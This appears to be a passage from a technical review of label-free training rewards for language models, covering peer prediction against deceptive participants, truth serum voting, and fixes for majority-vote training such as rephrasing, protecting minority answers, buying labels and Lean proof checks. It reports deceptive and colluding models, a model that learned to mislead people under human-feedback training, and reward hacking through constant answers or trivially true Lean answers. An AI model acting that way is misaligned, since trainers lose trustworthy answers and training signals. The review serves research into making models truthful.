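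Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. SmolLM-135M, an expert with 0.135 billion parameters, scored the answers.

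Qiu and colleagues paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones to make 120,000 pairs. They used these for direct preference optimization, a training method that makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The damaged model regained most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when either the same tiny expert or a model with 7 billion parameters graded the answers directly.

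This is an impressive result for such a small expert, but the setup favored truth in two ways. Three of the four participants were honest, so the peers an honest answer had to predict were usually honest too. Qiu and colleagues also scored all the answers before training began, so the model and its peers could not adapt to the scoring together. That joint adaptation is how a learning population drifts into a wrong equilibrium.

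### How well the scores track the truth

The same scores can rank models that were not trained on them. With Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) as the expert, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model tended to score higher than the 70-billion version, which tended to score higher than the 8-billion one. Qiu and colleagues also found an overall correlation of 0.50 between average score and average accuracy across models and topics, but it varied a great deal by subject.

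| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Higher scores were associated with lower accuracy in general knowledge. One possible reason is that a popular misconception predicts other models' answers better than a little-known fact does. Models are less likely to share a mathematical error, since there are many ways to get a calculation wrong.

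The results are worse for individual answers. This table shows how the scores correlated with correctness, and how well a model of the same size did when asked to grade each answer from 1 to 10.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
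| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. That can explain why the correlations here are small, but not why two of them are negative. A trainer using the largest expert would do better to ask it for a grade.

### When half the participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues also told some participants to answer honestly and others to write false but convincing answers. The scores separated the two groups best when the expert was much smaller than the participants, even when it was over 100 times smaller. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge.

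Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on what Alice says, so a false answer from her harms the weak expert's prediction more. Another possibility is that a strong expert learns from the earlier questions how Alice's lies relate to Bob's answers. Lies it can decode are as useful for prediction as the truth, which is why relabelling ties with honesty in the theorem.

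Size is not the only factor, though. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, a related expert with 1.5 billion parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 77% of them. An expert with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44%, and one with 7 billion on 74%.

The theorem can't explain success with two participants. If each is scored only on how well their answer helps predict the other's, an expert that followed probability theory exactly would give both the same score, because Alice's answer makes Bob's more likely by the same factor as Bob's makes Alice's. Any difference in their scores must come from the expert's imperfect predictions.

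The hardest test for the theory varied how many of four participants, all copies of Llama-3.1-8B, were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceptive answers scored higher. If models copied whichever strategy scored best, honesty would spread in a population that started 75% honest and die out in one that started 50% honest. The plain matching reward in the running example has the same kind of threshold, at 80%.

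Honest answers did better with a smaller expert, SmolLM-360M. They scored higher than deceptive ones when one or two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also asked what a single participant would gain by changing its answer while the others kept theirs. With this expert, a participant scored higher on average by being honest in every case, even with three deceptive peers, so a deceptive majority would not be stable.

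To check that the scores don't simply reward similarity to an honest majority, they used three honest and three deceptive models from different families. Small experts still did best. The results were similar with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to. However, they state that their theorems cover only participants who deceive alone, not those who collude. A trainer who uses this reward needs either a reason to think that most participants start out honest or an expert that has already performed well against a dishonest majority.

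### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Kong's four-question mechanism instead. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. Each discriminator earns the product of two determinants for each of the other discriminators. The generator earns a reward when its answers match the discriminators' majority verdict. A learning rule then adjusts how likely each model is to give each response, without retraining the models.

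Chen and colleagues designed this method to improve on the consensus game, in which a generator and one discriminator earn rewards for agreeing with each other. Those two can settle on a false answer, whereas Kong's payment gives no reward for constant verdicts. Chen and colleagues also prove that the models' strategies converge to a truthful equilibrium.

The convergence result depends on where the models start. The proof confines each model's strategy to a small neighbourhood around a reference strategy, such as truthful reporting. This rules out relabelling by assumption, because a model that swapped every verdict would be far outside that neighbourhood. Without this restriction, Feng and colleagues' learning players could both end up swapping their verdicts.

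Even inside the neighbourhood, the discriminators can make the same errors. In the 50/50 running example, two discriminators that always did so would earn as much as players who report the dot, or 16 times what they would earn if their errors were independent. The second discriminator would add no information, and the generator would learn to fit their shared errors.

Chen and colleagues report that, on three sets of exam-style questions, accuracy was more than 10% higher than with existing methods, and models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat one with 65 billion. A simple majority vote might produce some of this gain without the game. If three discriminators are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 75% of the time when they all make the same errors.

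### Truth serum with four models

Shared errors are also a problem for the Bayesian Truth Serum, which favours answers that are more common than people predicted. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu used several versions of it to choose between the verdicts of four language models on 871 code-review items. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, a statistically significant difference. The same pattern appeared on 150 questions from three general benchmarks.

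The serum can beat a majority vote when an informed minority predicts the majority's mistake. Suppose 30% of a crowd know that *embarazada* means "pregnant" and correctly predict that 30% will say so. The other 70% say "embarrassed" and expect only 5% to disagree. The average prediction for "pregnant" is about 9% using the serum's geometric mean (an ordinary average would give 12.5%). The correct answer wins because its actual share, 30%, is higher than predicted.

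Models trained on much the same text are less likely to divide in this way. If all four share the misconception, none of them gives the right answer or predicts that the others will miss it. Liu attributes the result partly to shared training data, which breaks the serum's assumption that voters' errors are independent once the truth is known. Liu's other two reasons are that the models weren't trying to maximise a reward and that their stated confidence isn't a coherent probability. Four voters are also very few, since the original method needs a large crowd.

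The serum did reduce the average gap between the models' combined confidence and accuracy by 21% to 32%. Liu therefore recommends it for estimating uncertainty, not as a replacement for voting. The experiment used the serum to choose answers rather than to train models, so it doesn't show what models would learn from being rewarded this way.

### Repairing the majority vote

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. The main proposals for repairing majority-vote training differ in how much independent evidence they add.

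| Change to the training | Wrong outcome it prevents | Wrong outcome it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Compare votes across rephrased questions | Errors that depend on the wording | Constant answers and misconceptions |
| Protect minority answers while the vote is unsettled | Some unlucky lock-in on contested questions | Constant answers and errors that nothing challenges |
| Buy true answers for some questions | Constant answers, and misconceptions where there is a label | Confident errors on unlabelled questions |
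| Reward only answers that pass an outside check | Most false answers, including constant ones | Errors in the check itself |

All four have to work early, because once every sample gives the same wrong answer, even a true label produces no update under GRPO. Hwang and colleagues found that lock-in was already permanent well before that point.

### Rephrasing the question

In the rephrasing method, called Co-rewarding, the model also answers a reworded version of each question. As He et al. formulate it, an attempt earns 1 if it matches the majority answer to the original wording and another 1 if it matches the majority answer to the new wording.

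Suppose a wrong answer is the most common one under the original wording and the correct answer is the most common under the new one. Each answer earns 1, so the reward no longer favours the error. But a misconception that is the most common answer under both wordings earns 2, while the correct answer earns nothing. A model that answers 0 whatever the wording also earns 2.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) say in *JURY-RL* that comparing answers to two wordings of a question often makes training more stable, but usually only delays the point at which the model exploits the reward, because shortcuts eventually spread to every wording. We should expect this if the same model answers both versions.

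### Protecting a minority that may be right

Lin and colleagues, who named the extinction window, turned their warning sign into a training method. For each question, it tracks the flip rate, the share of recent steps in which the majority answer changed. It then makes three changes:

- It reduces the reward for matching the majority while the flip rate is high.
- During this time, it also gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
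- If a question was once contested but one answer now dominates, it skips some of the updates on that question.

Compared with ordinary majority-vote training, average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The share of questions that Llama got worse at fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. Lin and colleagues found the method most useful where a model's starting accuracy is 30% to 70%.

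The flip rate shows that an answer is contested, but not which side is right, so the small reward protects wrong minority answers as well as correct ones. If a misconception has 90% of the votes from the start, the majority never flips and no other answer has enough votes to be protected. The method does slightly reduce rewards for answers that have never been contested, but this also slows learning when such an answer is correct.

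Mehrish and Vascon instead change how the model's attempts choose a winner. They apply replicator dynamics to a single set of attempts, as if each were a strategy in a population. Attempts support one another only if they give the same answer, and they do so more strongly if their reasoning is similar and the model was confident when writing them. A correct group of size *n* beats a larger wrong group of size *m* if

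support within the correct group > (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × support within the wrong group

If 8 attempts are correct and 24 are wrong, the correct group's support has to be about 3.3 times (23/7) as strong to win. Similar reasoning can at most double that support, so the correct attempts also need to be more confident. When Mehrish and Vascon removed either similarity or confidence from the method, it did little better than a vote.

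With both, training raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and test, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. The advantage reached 7.5 points in one case where the vote was uncertain. But the method fails when the model is more confident in its wrong attempts than in its correct ones, as it would be with a firmly held misconception.

### Buying true answers

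True labels add evidence that the model can't produce by agreeing with itself. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first showed that wrong majority votes made their models collapse. When they removed the questions with a wrong majority, training remained stable. They then asked how much a trainer could gain by getting the correct answers to 20% of the questions.

The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

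| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with true labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, with true labels for the 20% where they change the update most | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, with true labels for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for every question | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

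Labels for a random fifth of the questions added almost nothing. Random spot checks can keep people honest because a person who doesn't know which of her reports the collector will check has a reason to be careful with all of them. But a model can't anticipate a check when it generates samples, so a label helps only through the update it produces, and the other 80% of the questions still produce updates from votes.

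Some labels are much more useful than others. Wang and colleagues measure a label's usefulness by how far its rewards, after GRPO's adjustment, differ from those based on the vote. If the vote is right, the difference is zero. The difference is largest when the majority is wrong and every other attempt is correct, because the label and the vote then push the model in opposite directions. If no attempt is correct, the label can cancel a harmful update but can't move the model toward a better answer.

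A trainer can't calculate this value without already knowing the answer, so the method, CARE, predicts it. One small network estimates which votes are reliable, using features such as the spread of the answers and the model's internal state. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimated reliability. A second network selects which of the remaining questions to buy labels for, and CARE leaves the rest out of training.

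Leaving out some questions seems to matter, as does choosing the right labels. The method in the fourth row of the table chose its labels with full knowledge of the answers but kept all the other votes, and it did worse than CARE for all three models. Random labels also worked better when Wang and colleagues trained on them alone, without the votes.

A model that always answered 0 would get no reward on most labelled questions, so labels discourage this equilibrium as long as some samples still give other answers. Confident misconceptions are harder to catch, because CARE is least likely to request a label where the vote looks reliable. The networks learn to estimate reliability from the labels already collected, which come mainly from questions that looked doubtful.

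### Letting a proof checker decide

For some questions, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues give the example of integration, where the right formula may be hard to find but a computer can quickly test a candidate formula at a number of points. Computers can also run programs against tests, and proof assistants can check every step of a proof. Such checks don't become less reliable as the model's answers converge.

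Chen, Fu and colleagues combine voting with a proof assistant. The most common answer becomes the candidate. Other models translate it and the question into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and look for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, attempts with that answer earn 1 and all others earn 0. The vote only determines which answer to check, so a shared falsehood earns no positive reward merely for being popular.

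Often there is no proof, because the answer is wrong, the translation failed or the search ran out of time. The method then penalises the majority answer and rewards each of the others according to how common it is among the non-majority answers. Suppose six attempts give A, three give B and one gives C. With the penalty setting at 1, each A receives −0.24, each B receives 0.46 and C receives 0.06.

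This fallback keeps an unproved majority answer from becoming fixed, but it again rewards agreement among the remaining answers. It can also do harm on hard questions, because if A is correct but the prover can't find a proof, training pushes the model away from A and towards B. If all ten attempts say A, the fallback gives every attempt 0, so it can't change an answer that the model already always gives.

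In tests on three models, the method trained more stably than other methods without labels. For single attempts, it was about as accurate as training on the correct answers. Proofs also have an advantage over votes without any training. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model's majority answer was right on 52.9% of 630 maths problems. Choosing an answer that Lean could verify, and using the majority answer when there was none, raised this to 59.8%.

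A valid proof guarantees only that the formal statement is true, and the statement may not match the question. Lin, Zhang and colleagues describe a problem in which some children share 12 sweets and get 4 each, so there are 3 children. The formal translation left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted 6 as well as the correct answer, 3.

If a question has a single answer and the prover proves two different ones, the translation must be wrong. This test detected faulty translations for 6.1% of the statements from three openly available translation models, and for 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, did the translating. Both figures are minimums because the test misses a faulty translation unless the prover proves two answers.

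A model can also pass the check with an answer that is true but useless. If it is asked for all the real numbers whose square is 4, it can answer "the set of real numbers whose square is 4". Lean accepts this, and models in training can learn to exploit it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues prevent this by letting their prover propose new answers only if they are whole numbers or decimals. That restriction works for a maths competition, but not for a question whose answer is a formula or an explanation.
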